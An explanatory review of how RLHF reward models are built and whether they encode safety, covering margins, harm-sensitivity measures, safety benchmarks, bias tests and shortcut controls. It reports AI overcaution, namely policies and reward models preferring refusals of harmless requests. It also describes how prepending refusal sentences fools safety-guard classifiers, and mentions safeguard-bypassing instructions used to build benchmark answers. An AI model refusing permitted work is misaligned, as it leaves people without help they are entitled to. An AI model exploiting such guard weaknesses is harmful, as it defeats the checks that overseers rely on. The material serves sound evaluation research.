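# Whether reward models encode safety, and whether training teams measure it

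## Reward models and what it means for one to encode safety

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number rating how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train language models such as chat assistants. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model is trained on people's judgements of answers.

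Developers need the reward model because people cannot read and grade every answer that a policy writes during training. The policy therefore learns from the model's scores and only indirectly from people. Training pushes it towards whatever the scores favour, which could be safe conduct or could be satisfying the user, even when the user wants help with a crime. Some reward models are trained only on judgements about helpfulness, and it isn't obvious in advance whether such a model will score a helpful but dangerous answer above a safe one. Checking is harder than it sounds, partly because "the reward model encodes safety" can mean several things.

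### How developers build a reward model

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. They replace its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. The other layers stay, so the reward model starts with whatever the base model learned about language and the world, presumably including a good deal about which requests are dangerous. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how a team at OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team used reward models with 6 billion parameters throughout, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

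The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking one as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

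P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean a coin flip. A gap of 1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training then minimises the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all the pairs. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the order reverses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences.

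Nothing in this formula concerns safety, so anything a reward model has learned about safety came from the pairs, the base model, or both.

### Why only differences count

The loss constrains only the margin, which is the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. As a made-up example, suppose one user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat unnoticed, and another asks how to get into their own flat after losing the key. For each request, a reward model scores a refusal and a set of instructions.

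| Prompt | Answer | Score | Score after adding 10 to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's flat | Refusal (chosen) | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Neighbour's flat | Instructions (rejected) | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Own flat | Instructions (chosen) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Own flat | Refusal (rejected) | −3.0 | −3.0 |

On the neighbour's flat prompt, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is −log σ(1.5), or about 0.20, both before and after the addition. But the burglary instructions score half a point below the locksmith's advice before the addition and 9.5 points above it afterwards. Anyone who compared those two raw scores would conclude from one column that the model penalises burglary and from the other that it rewards it, although the training loss is the same in both. Comparing margins gives the same result in both columns, with refusal scoring 1.5 points above the other response on the first prompt and 4.0 points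 below it on the second.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved the general result. Adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and it also leaves unchanged the policy that training would ideally reach. The reason is easy to see from the formula for that ideal policy. RLHF normally penalises the policy for drifting away from its starting point, and if β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

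(probability under the starting policy) × e^(r / β).

Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum to give probabilities.

Researchers who build reward models know this but don't always act on it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of Anthropic's method, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write that the scores are "not directly meaningful" and measure gender bias by score differences instead. A few lines later they compare raw scores across different conversations and find that chatbot replies labeled "harmful" score lower than the rest. That result is suggestive, because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so its offsets are unlikely to be as arbitrary as the 10 points above. But the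 loss doesn't guarantee that the offsets are meaningful.

OpenAI's team shifted its reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but a single shift for the whole model does not make scores comparable across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that theory does not require both answers in a training pair to share a prompt, and that mixed pairs even improve the quality of the labels under certain assumptions about how scores spread. A model trained on mixed pairs would have scores with some meaning across prompts. For a model trained on ordinary pairs, the meaningful quantity is the margin, the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

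### Helpfulness, harmlessness and refusal

The field's vocabulary comes largely from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), who proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, "as long as this isn't harmful". It does so concisely and asks follow-up questions when it needs more information. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to aid in dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. They note that what counts as harmful varies across people, cultures and the settings where the assistant is used.

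A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. A typical trigger is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes such prompts as "lexically unsafe but semantically safe". In *XSTest* (2023), a test suite built to detect over-refusal, one configuration of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 harmless prompts in one category. A good assistant therefore has to comply with safe prompts as well as refuse unsafe ones. A test that scores only the refusals will give a perfect score to an assistant that refuses everything.

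Askell and colleagues' definition makes a harmful answer unhelpful, but labels often treat helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Bai and colleagues collected a set of comparisons for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which was treated as the worse one in training. The crowdworkers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. OpenAI's team told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, even if a request was potentially harmful, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the finished models. It also stopped asking labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because that took too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

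A response labelled "more helpful" may be more or less safe than the alternative. One team's labellers may rate instructions for a burglary as less helpful because helping a burglar is bad, while another team's may rate them as more helpful because the user asked for them. The term "helpfulness-only" doesn't specify which kind of label a reward model learned from.

### Scorers that are not trained on pairs

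Some training setups replace or supplement the reward model with an ordinary language model given written grading instructions. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the prompt for one such judge. The judge must act as an expert rater of harmful answers, consider whether the answer is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives consequential advice carelessly, and reply yes or no. Other setups use a rule-based reward, in which a grader checks the answer against written rules, for example that a refusal should be short and not insult the user.

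A yes-or-no verdict is meant to have the same meaning on every prompt, which largely removes the problem of arbitrary offsets. But the verdict may still depend on alarming words and miss the harm, and a policy trained on it may not end up safer. A judge that checks only for harm will also pass a refusal to explain how to boil an egg, since that refusal harms nobody. Everything below also applies to these scorers, except that a plain list of rules has no activations to inspect.

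### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a reward model encodes safety may be making any of the following claims.

1. Ranking: when a request is harmful, the model scores the safe answer above the unsafe one.
2. Representation: an observer can read harmfulness from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to a score.
3. Dependence: the score relies on that information, and would change if someone removed it.
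4. Effect: a policy trained against the score behaves more safely.

Each calls for its own kind of evidence, and each can be true while the next is false.

A reward model can rank safe answers above unsafe ones without representing harm. For example, a scorer that adds five points to any answer that opens with an apology and a refusal would pass every test in which the safe answer is a refusal, but it would contain no information about harm. Trained networks can come close to this. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on harmlessness comparisons alone and tested them on pairs taken from *XSTest*. When the request was harmful, the models scored the refusal higher in 98.67% of pairs on average. When the request was harmless, they scored the answer higher in only 5.76%. Together, these results show that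 the models preferred to refuse almost anything. They may still hold some information about harm, since they started out as language models, but their high score on the harmful requests is not evidence of it.

Representation can hold without dependence. To look for a property inside a network, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts the property. Take a toy reward model with two activations, h₁ for harmfulness and h₂ for fluency, and the score

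r = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂.

A probe will read harmfulness from h₁ perfectly, even though setting h₁ to zero will change no score. This is the standard objection to probes, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that support it. Sometimes a probe recovers a property with high accuracy, yet removing that property barely affects the model's performance. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), attributes part of this to "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Reward models seem especially prone to this problem. A base model trained on a large part of the internet very likely distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones, and it probably still does after developers change the last layer to make a reward model. Finding that distinction in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that it affects the scores.

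A reward model can also represent harm, depend on it, and reward it. In the toy model, replacing the 0 with a 3 makes harmful answers gain points. The probe works as well as before, and the score now depends on what the probe detects, but harmful answers rank above safe ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) contains what looks like a real instance. Fine-tuning a state-of-the-art reward model on 1,000 preference pairs that favoured the harmful answer, all from one domain, inverted its preferences in seven domains absent from the new data. A model with no information about which answer was harmful would have ended up near chance in those domains. Consistent inversion requires the score to track harm, or something that reliably accompanies harm, with the wrong sign. So evidence from inside the network has to show not only that a representation of harm affects the score, but also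 in which direction.

A reward model's scores can depend on safety, and rank outputs correctly, without making the trained policy safer. The clearest example is a coding error recorded in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the policy close to natural language. The learned scores were as informative as before, but training now favored low-scoring text, so the policy produced fluent text that was as negative as it could make it, "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

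This can also happen without a bug. In a simplified version of the neighbour's flat example, the policy has only two answers available and refuses 1% of the time before training. The refusal scores 1.5 points higher than the explanation of how to break in. By the formula for the ideal policy, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^(1.5 / β). With β = 1, the refusal rate rises to about 4%, so the policy still explains how to break in 96 times out of 100. With β = 0.1, it refuses practically always. The reward model and its ranking are the same in both runs, but the lower β gives the modest 1.5-point margin more weight.

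A reward model makes a policy safer in a useful sense only if harmful answers become rarer without a comparable rise in over-refusal. At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. They attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Those policies would have done well on a measure that counted only harmful answers.

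A team can establish the effect directly without establishing the other claims. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from Anthropic, compares policies trained on helpfulness feedback alone with policies trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness feedback, and finds the latter significantly more harmless. That comparison may be enough for a team that only wants to know whether its pipeline works. It does not show whether the reward model tracked harm or just rewarded refusals, which matters once users send requests unlike the ones in training.

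A finding about one reward model also can't be assumed to hold for another. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten high-ranking open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a set of value-laden questions. The models' rankings of the answers differed substantially, even between models from the same developer with similar training objectives.

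### Refusing dangerous requests is one part of safety

In most of the examples so far, a user asks for something and the safe response is either to help or to decline. Much of what people want from a safe system does not fit that form. Honesty means giving accurate information and admitting ignorance. Avoiding sycophancy means not endorsing a mistaken belief or praising a bad plan to please the user. For systems that act on a computer, staying within authorised scope means using only the accounts, files and permissions that the user has granted. In all three cases, the request can be innocent and both of the responses being compared can comply with it, so the harm lies in how they comply. A reward model could rank refusal and compliance correctly every time and still favour a flattering answer, or an agent that deleted a file without authorisation.

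Honesty is the best documented of these gaps. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and reached 86% accuracy, above the average human score of 75% that another group had reported. The models were confidently wrong in a handful of cases, all of them failures of honesty. In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The reward models strongly favoured the other answer, which is fluent and detailed but gives the wrong number of electors. Researchers had written this misleading answer by hand, and the models had trained only on machine-written text, so the example may overstate the problem. But the crowdworkers who labelled the training data tended to favour answers with web links that did not work, which suggests that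 some of the fault was in the labels.

Even harmlessness covers more than refusal, because Askell and colleagues defined it to include not being discriminatory. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to words for certain groups, including "Jews" and "Black people". They suspect this is a side effect of harmlessness training, because a model that has learned to give low scores to hateful text about a group may also give low scores to the group's name.

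Public tests mostly omit these matters or put them in another category. Tanwar and Atanasova took tasks from three widely used reward model benchmarks and sorted them into helpfulness and harmlessness. Nearly all of the eight harmlessness tasks test whether the model prefers a refusal or an answer, with names such as "Refusals Dangerous", "Do Not Answer" and "XSTest Should Respond". They put Factuality, the task closest to honesty, under helpfulness. No task in either group specifically tests sycophancy or authorised scope.

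## Testing which answer a reward model prefers

Anyone who can run a reward model can test its ranking without looking inside it or training a policy. The tester takes a prompt, writes a safe answer and an unsafe one, and sees which scores higher. These tests run quickly, but their results are easy to misread. One widely used set of 1,865 prompts takes about eight minutes on a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

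### Running a two-sided test

A two-sided test checks whether a reward model prefers a refusal when the request is harmful and an answer when a similar request is harmless. It has four steps.

1. Choose a set of harmful prompts and write a harmless twin for each, changing as little as possible. "How can I read my partner's messages without her knowing?" might become "How can I read my own messages on a second phone?"
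2. Write a refusal and a compliant answer to every prompt, so that each pair of twins has four answers.
3. Score each answer together with its prompt, laid out in the conversation format that the reward model expects.
4. Count how often the refusal wins on the harmful prompts and how often the compliant answer wins on the harmless ones, and report the two percentages separately.

Each harmful prompt needs a harmless counterpart that is similar in topic and wording. If the harmful prompts are about weapons and the harmless ones are about cakes, a reward model can do well on the test by reacting to the topic or to a few alarming words.

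A reward model that always prefers refusals scores 100% on the harmful prompts and 0% on the harmless ones. If the two sets are the same size, its average is 50%, the same as expected from random choice, so a strongly biased model and one with no preference can have the same average. If the harmful set is larger, the model that always prefers refusals averages above 50%.

Real reward models differ in this way. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, tested more than 80 openly available models and found three patterns on safety prompts. The table gives one example of each pattern, with the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the right answer.

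| Model | Dangerous requests (refusal is right) | XSTest, harmful prompts (refusal is right) | XSTest, harmless prompts (answering is right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 |

ArmoRM and Qwen both score 93.0% on the dangerous requests, but Qwen prefers to refuse more than half of the harmless prompts and ArmoRM only about one in eight. A developer who looked only at the dangerous requests would miss this difference. UltraRM almost always prefers to answer, so it does well on the harmless prompts but badly on the dangerous ones. Lambert and colleagues attribute this pattern to a focus on helpfulness without much notion of safety.

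Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is a chat model, not a purpose-built reward model. Developers can train a chat model directly on preference pairs, which gives it an implicit reward. An answer scores well if training made it more likely. Many entries in public comparisons are chat models trained this way.

### Harm sensitivity

Counting wins uses only the sign of each margin. The size of the margin can sometimes show that a reward model reacts to harm even though it ranks the answers wrongly.

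Call the score of the compliant answer minus the score of the refusal the compliance margin. Harm sensitivity is the compliance margin on the harmless prompt minus the compliance margin on the harmful one:

harm sensitivity = [r(harmless, comply) − r(harmless, refuse)] − [r(harmful, comply) − r(harmful, refuse)]

A positive value means the reward model favours compliance less when the request is harmful. Each bracket compares two answers to the same prompt, so any arbitrary prompt-specific offset cancels out.

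Suppose that a reward model gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Comply | Refuse | Compliance margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.2 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
| Harmless twin | 1.4 | −2.4 | 3.8 |

On the harmful prompt, the model wrongly scores the compliant answer above the refusal, by a margin of 2.2. The margin on the harmless prompt is 3.8, so the model's harm sensitivity is 3.8 − 2.2 = 1.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these margins predict that people would prefer the compliant answer 90% of the time on the harmful prompt and 98% of the time on the harmless one. The harmful request therefore cuts the odds in favour of compliance from about 45 to 1 to about 9 to 1, a factor of five (e^1.6 ≈ 5). Something about the harmful request, or about the way its answers are written, lowers the margin, but not by enough to overcome the model's general preference for compliance.

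It helps to put this model, A, beside two other invented ones.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance margin, harmful prompt | 2.2 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| Compliance margin, harmless twin | 3.8 | −3.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two margins | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Harm sensitivity | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Harmful prompts ranked correctly? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless prompts ranked correctly? | Yes | No | Yes |

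Models A and C have the same harm sensitivity and differ only in their general tilt towards compliance, which is 3.0 for A and zero for C. That tilt is enough to make A's ranking wrong, so a policy trained on A's scores would still learn to comply with the harmful request. Model B has no harm sensitivity, yet it beats A on refusal accuracy because it favours refusal on every request. Harm sensitivity therefore can't replace the two percentages, but it does show whether a model with a strong tilt in either direction still distinguishes the two requests. This matters most for reward models trained only on helpfulness, which may favour compliance on nearly every prompt.

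A value of 1.6 from one pair of twins is very weak evidence that the reward model responds to harm. Most of the effect in the example comes from the score of −2.4 for refusing the harmless request, which may be low because the refusal was curt or badly written. If a better-written refusal had scored −0.8, the compliance margin on the harmless twin would have been 2.2, the same as on the harmful prompt, and harm sensitivity would have been zero. A tester needs many pairs of twins, and several phrasings of each request, refusal and compliant answer, to get an informative average. Even then, a stock refusal phrase can distort every pair in the same direction, and adding more pairs with the same phrase won't correct this.

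Harm sensitivity is also hard to compare between models because reward models use very different scales. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, measured how much a score changed when they swapped a male pronoun for a female one in sentences about occupations. The average absolute change was 0.002 points for ArmoRM-8B and 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B, another open reward model. They attributed the gap to scale rather than to a bias thousands of times larger. One remedy is to report the share of twins for which harm sensitivity is positive, since multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant doesn't change that share.

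### What the public benchmarks compare

Three benchmarks supply most of the published numbers. All of them report accuracy, so none gives harm sensitivity directly.

| Benchmark | Size of the safety part | Answers compared | Chance level | Includes cases where answering is right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 740 pairs | 2 | 50% | Yes, 250 |
| RewardBench 2 | 450 prompts | 4, of which 1 is right | 25% | No |
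| RM-Bench | Part of a set of 1,327 cases | 2 at a time | 50% | Yes |

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, is the oldest of these tests. Its safety section includes two sets of 100 prompts each that ask for dangerous or offensive material, and 136 prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of questions that a language model should decline. The remaining 404 come from XSTest, a test suite for over-refusal. XSTest was written for chat models, so RewardBench adds a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt. The right answer is a refusal in 154 of these pairs, and the other 250 use harmless prompts containing a word or phrase that might trigger a refusal.

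XSTest lets RewardBench test for over-refusal as well as unsafe answers, but the published safety score combines the two. Refusal is right in 490 of the 740 pairs. If every pair counts equally, a model that always prefers the refusal gets 66%, well above the chance level of 50%, and a model that always prefers the answer gets 34%. Readers interested in over-refusal have to look up the XSTest results separately. The sets of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer also differ in size, so not every prompt can have its own matching prompt in the other set.

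*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with mostly new prompts. In its safety section, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and must give the highest score to the only one that does not comply. One prompt is a request for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The correct answer is a refusal that mentions infections and scarring, while the other three give instructions. The prompts and the rules for judging compliance come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a language model should not simply fulfil. The rules allow partial refusals where appropriate. Malik and colleagues checked every example by hand and left out categories that people disagree on, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person.

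Writing the wrong answers was difficult because most recent chat models refused these requests. Malik and colleagues therefore included models with deliberately weak safeguards, and used instructions designed to get round other models' safety training. As a result, some of the wrong answers may be easier to spot than those a policy would write during training.

RewardBench 2's safety test offers four answers per case, so guessing scores only 25%, which leaves more room between guessing and a good score. But the right answer is always a non-compliant one, so the test doesn't penalize a model for favoring refusal too often. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models, which preferred refusals for almost any request, still scored 69.68%. These were small models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, so a larger model with the same fault might score considerably higher.

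RM-Bench can reveal when a reward model prefers refusals even where it should prefer a response. It draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench but varies the style and length of the answers, to check that a model isn't just rewarding polish. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 1,327 cases across chat, code, mathematics and safety. The safety cases are split into those where the model should prefer a refusal and those where it should prefer a response. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models scored 97.39% on the first group and 11.56% on the second. Because RM-Bench and RewardBench have overlapping prompts, good results on both are weaker evidence than good results on two unrelated tests.

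### How leading models score

ArmoRM had the best safety score, 92.2%, among the 20 leading open models in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 RewardBench results. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest because the best models have little room left to improve. INF-ORM-70B had the highest overall average in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's set, at 95.0%, and they describe the benchmark as close to saturation at the top. Some test prompts also appeared in training data. Skywork-Reward's developers removed 4,957 preference pairs from the training set for this popular family of reward models because the pairs overlapped with RewardBench's prompts.

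Malik and colleagues list 21 top models on RewardBench 2 as of June 2025, with safety scores between 88.1% and 96.9%. The three highest are Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (96.9%), Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (96.7%) and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (96.4%). The gap between first and third is about two prompts out of 450, which is too small to rank them. Safety is one of the easier parts of the benchmark. The same 21 models score between 35.0% and 66.3% on following precise instructions.

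Commercial chat models acting as judges did somewhat worse on safety than the best purpose-built reward models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 90.3%, Claude Opus 4 89.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.1%. These lower scores may not mean that the chat models judge harm less well. Malik and colleagues note that the providers' safety filters may have blocked some requests. Because the test is one-sided, part of the reward models' lead could also come from a stronger general preference for refusals. All four judges are more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

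Both the preference pairs and the starting model affect these scores. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on different data, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter chat model. On safety, the best one trained on a general mixture of preferences scored 81.1%, the best one trained on Skywork's collection scored 88.0%, and the best one trained on both scored 89.8%. With the combined data, a reward model built on the plain version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.7%, while one built on the chat-tuned version scored 89.6%. But with Qwen 2.5 7B, the plain version led to a higher score than the chat version, 83.1% compared with 79.8%.

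These results cover openly released reward models and commercial chat models used as judges, but not the reward models that frontier developers use in training. Lambert and colleagues put scores from some private providers on the public leaderboard for the first RewardBench. They left those scores out of the paper because nobody else could reproduce them.

### Safety alongside other social judgements

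Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether a high safety score indicates that a reward model has good social judgement in general. They used 16 purpose-built reward models and 11 chat models scored through their implicit reward. They examined five of the purpose-built models in depth, all highly ranked on RewardBench: Skywork-8B, ArmoRM-8B, INF-ORM-70B, InternLM2-7B and Eurus-RM-7B. Researchers still use these older open models. Skywork-8B had more than 77,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the 30 days to late July 2026.

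The safety test used 1,183 pairs from a synthetic dataset published by the company Gretel, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. The five models preferred the safe answer in 84.0% (Eurus-RM-7B) to 92.2% (Skywork-8B) of pairs. Among the wider set of models, UltraRM-13B was the only purpose-built reward model to score below chance, at 31.9%. The dataset has no harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, so these results, like those from RewardBench 2, don't show whether a model also favors refusing harmless requests.

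Ghazaryan and Dönmez also split the pairs into five types of risk. Discrimination was the weakest category for four of the five models, with accuracies from 76.4% to 85.7%. The same four models reached at least 90.5% on information hazards, such as leaking personal data. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that safety training carries over less well to discriminatory harm than to harms that developers prohibit more explicitly. The gap between discrimination and information hazards is large enough to take seriously, but it is less certain that discrimination is the weakest category, because it has only 161 pairs and trails the next-weakest category by less than 1.5 percentage points for two of the four models. The models also aren't independent, since INF-ORM-70B was trained on data derived from Skywork's.

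Models that did well on safety did not always do well on other tests. The Moral Stories test measures whether a model prefers an action that follows a social norm to one that breaks it. Eurus-RM-7B, the weakest of the five on safety, scored highest on this test, at 95.1%. INF-ORM-70B had the highest RewardBench average but did not come first in any of the three tests with right answers, which covered safety, moral norms and ethics.

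Averages were especially misleading for stereotypes. StereoSet, a test of social bias, gives a short context followed by a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical sentence. Skywork-8B looked neutral overall, preferring the stereotypical sentence in about 51% of pairs, because its biases on different topics roughly cancelled. It preferred the stereotype in about 64% of the pairs on gender and 58% on professions, but only 43% on race and 40% on religion. Across the 16 purpose-built reward models, 12 had a statistically significant preference for gender stereotypes and none had the reverse. Different tests of the same bias also disagreed. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in the sentences about occupations, yet on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five.

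Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested how well benchmark rank predicts these results by comparing RewardBench averages with their own results for the 24 models that had both. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.67 for safety and 0.76 for Moral Stories, so a high RewardBench rank is some evidence of a good result on either. It was lower for avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious stereotypes (0.52). It was −0.37 for gender stereotypes, which is not statistically significant, and −0.09 for pronoun preference.

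The positive correlation for racial and religious stereotypes arises mostly because some families of base models do better than others on both measures, and it disappears within families. Individual models also depart from the trend, so a developer who chooses a reward model by rank alone could easily pick a less safe one. For example, InternLM2-20B ranks above the 7-billion-parameter version on RewardBench but preferred the safe answer in only 71.2% of the safety pairs, against 87.9% for the smaller model.

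### How much the wording of the task matters

A reward model can also appear to fail because of a flaw in the test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez encountered this problem with ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. Its commonsense part includes short, nearly identical descriptions of actions, some morally acceptable and others not. In the first version of the test, the user's turn always asked whether the following action was morally acceptable, and the description of the action replaced the assistant's answer. The reward model should have scored the acceptable action above the unacceptable one, but neither description answers the question, so the model was scoring two strange replies.

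They then reworded the user's turn as a request to describe, in the first person, a morally acceptable action, so that one description was a good reply and the other a bad one. On 954 properly matched pairs, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy rose from 0.394 to 0.996. The reward model and the descriptions were the same both times, but the first score would suggest that the model tends to prefer wrongdoing and the second that it almost never errs. All five models scored at least 0.959 after the change.

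The original test had a second fault, which was that it paired neighbouring entries in the dataset, and in 806 of 1,560 cases this joined two unrelated texts. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore had to rebuild the pairs before they could measure the effect of the wording. Rewording did not improve every result. On the dataset's long Reddit posts, the models stayed only slightly above chance under both versions, so these cases seem difficult for them regardless of wording.

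Prompt wording can also change a conclusion about bias. In another part of StereoSet, the model chooses between a stereotypical sentence that fits the context and an irrelevant one. InternLM2-7B preferred the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs, so it seemed to avoid stereotypes so strongly that it ignored the context. When the prompt explicitly asked the model to continue the text, that figure fell to about 13%, in line with the other four models.

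The Gretel safety pairs are less exposed to this problem, since each has a real request in the user's turn and a direct reply in the assistant's. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not rerun them with different wording, so their results don't show how much the accuracies of 84.0% to 92.2% depend on the wording. They did test the effect of processing identical text in batches of a different size, which slightly alters the rounding of the calculations. This reversed between 2% and 20% of the pronoun preferences, depending on the model, and at most 4.3% of the preferences on StereoSet. The two scores in a pronoun pair were often so close that a rounding difference could change which was higher. A tester can find such cases by scoring every pair at two batch sizes and checking which preferences change.

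## Checking that the score follows harm and not wording

A reward model can pass a two-sided test even though its score hardly depends on how harmful the answers are. In a typical test pair, the safe answer is a short, apologetic refusal and the unsafe one is a long, confident set of instructions, often from a different language model. A reward model that gives higher scores to apologies, short answers or one model's style may rank such a pair correctly by accident.

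Testing with harmless twins of dangerous prompts reveals a reward model that rewards apologies everywhere, but not one that rewards them only when the prompt looks dangerous. The second model's score doesn't depend on whether the rest of the answer is harmful, so a policy trained on it could learn to apologise and then give the dangerous instructions anyway.

To rule this out, a tester changes the wording and keeps the harm the same, or the reverse.

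| Possible shortcut | Control | Result if the score follows harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Put a polite refusal in front of harmful instructions | The answer still scores below a safe one |
| Refusal phrases | Write a safe answer with no refusal phrase, such as advice on a legal alternative | It still scores above the harmful answer |
| Length | Write both answers at the same length, once short and once long | The safe answer wins at both lengths |
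| Tone | Write both answers in the same tone, once warm and once flat | The safe answer wins in both tones |
| One model's style | Have a single model write both answers, then repeat with another model | The safe answer wins whichever model wrote the pair |
| Agreement with the user | Add a false claim to the prompt, such as that two cleaning products are safe to mix | The answer that corrects the claim wins |
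| Exact wording | Swap in synonyms, add typing errors or translate the answers | The ranking stays the same |

### Refusal phrases

The two controls for refusal phrases work best together. Suppose a user wants to break into a neighbour's flat, and a reward model scores four answers (the scores are invented). The answer with no refusal phrase and no break-in instructions suggests phoning the neighbour.

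| | No burglary instructions | Burglary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a refusal phrase | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| No refusal phrase | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A standard test compares the ordinary refusal (3.0) with the bare instructions (0.0), which gives a comfortable margin of 3.0. But adding the refusal phrase raises the score by 2.4 on average (2.6 when the answer has no instructions and 2.2 when it does), while removing the instructions raises it by only 0.6 on average. The phrase therefore accounts for four fifths of the margin. The model also scores an apology followed by burglary instructions 1.8 points above the suggestion to phone the neighbour, a serious failure that the standard test would miss.

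Evidence that trained networks learn this shortcut comes from safety guards, which are classifiers that developers use to filter harmful text. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guards from six families, but no reward models. They suspected a problem because of the training data. In WildGuardMix, a widely used set, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and every refusal is labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data can reduce its error by treating refusal language as a sign of safety.

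They added a refusal sentence to the start of responses that people had labelled harmful, leaving the rest unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed the guard's classification from harmful to unharmful, then repeated the test with three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris". The table shows the share of all the harmful responses for which the classification changed.

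| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

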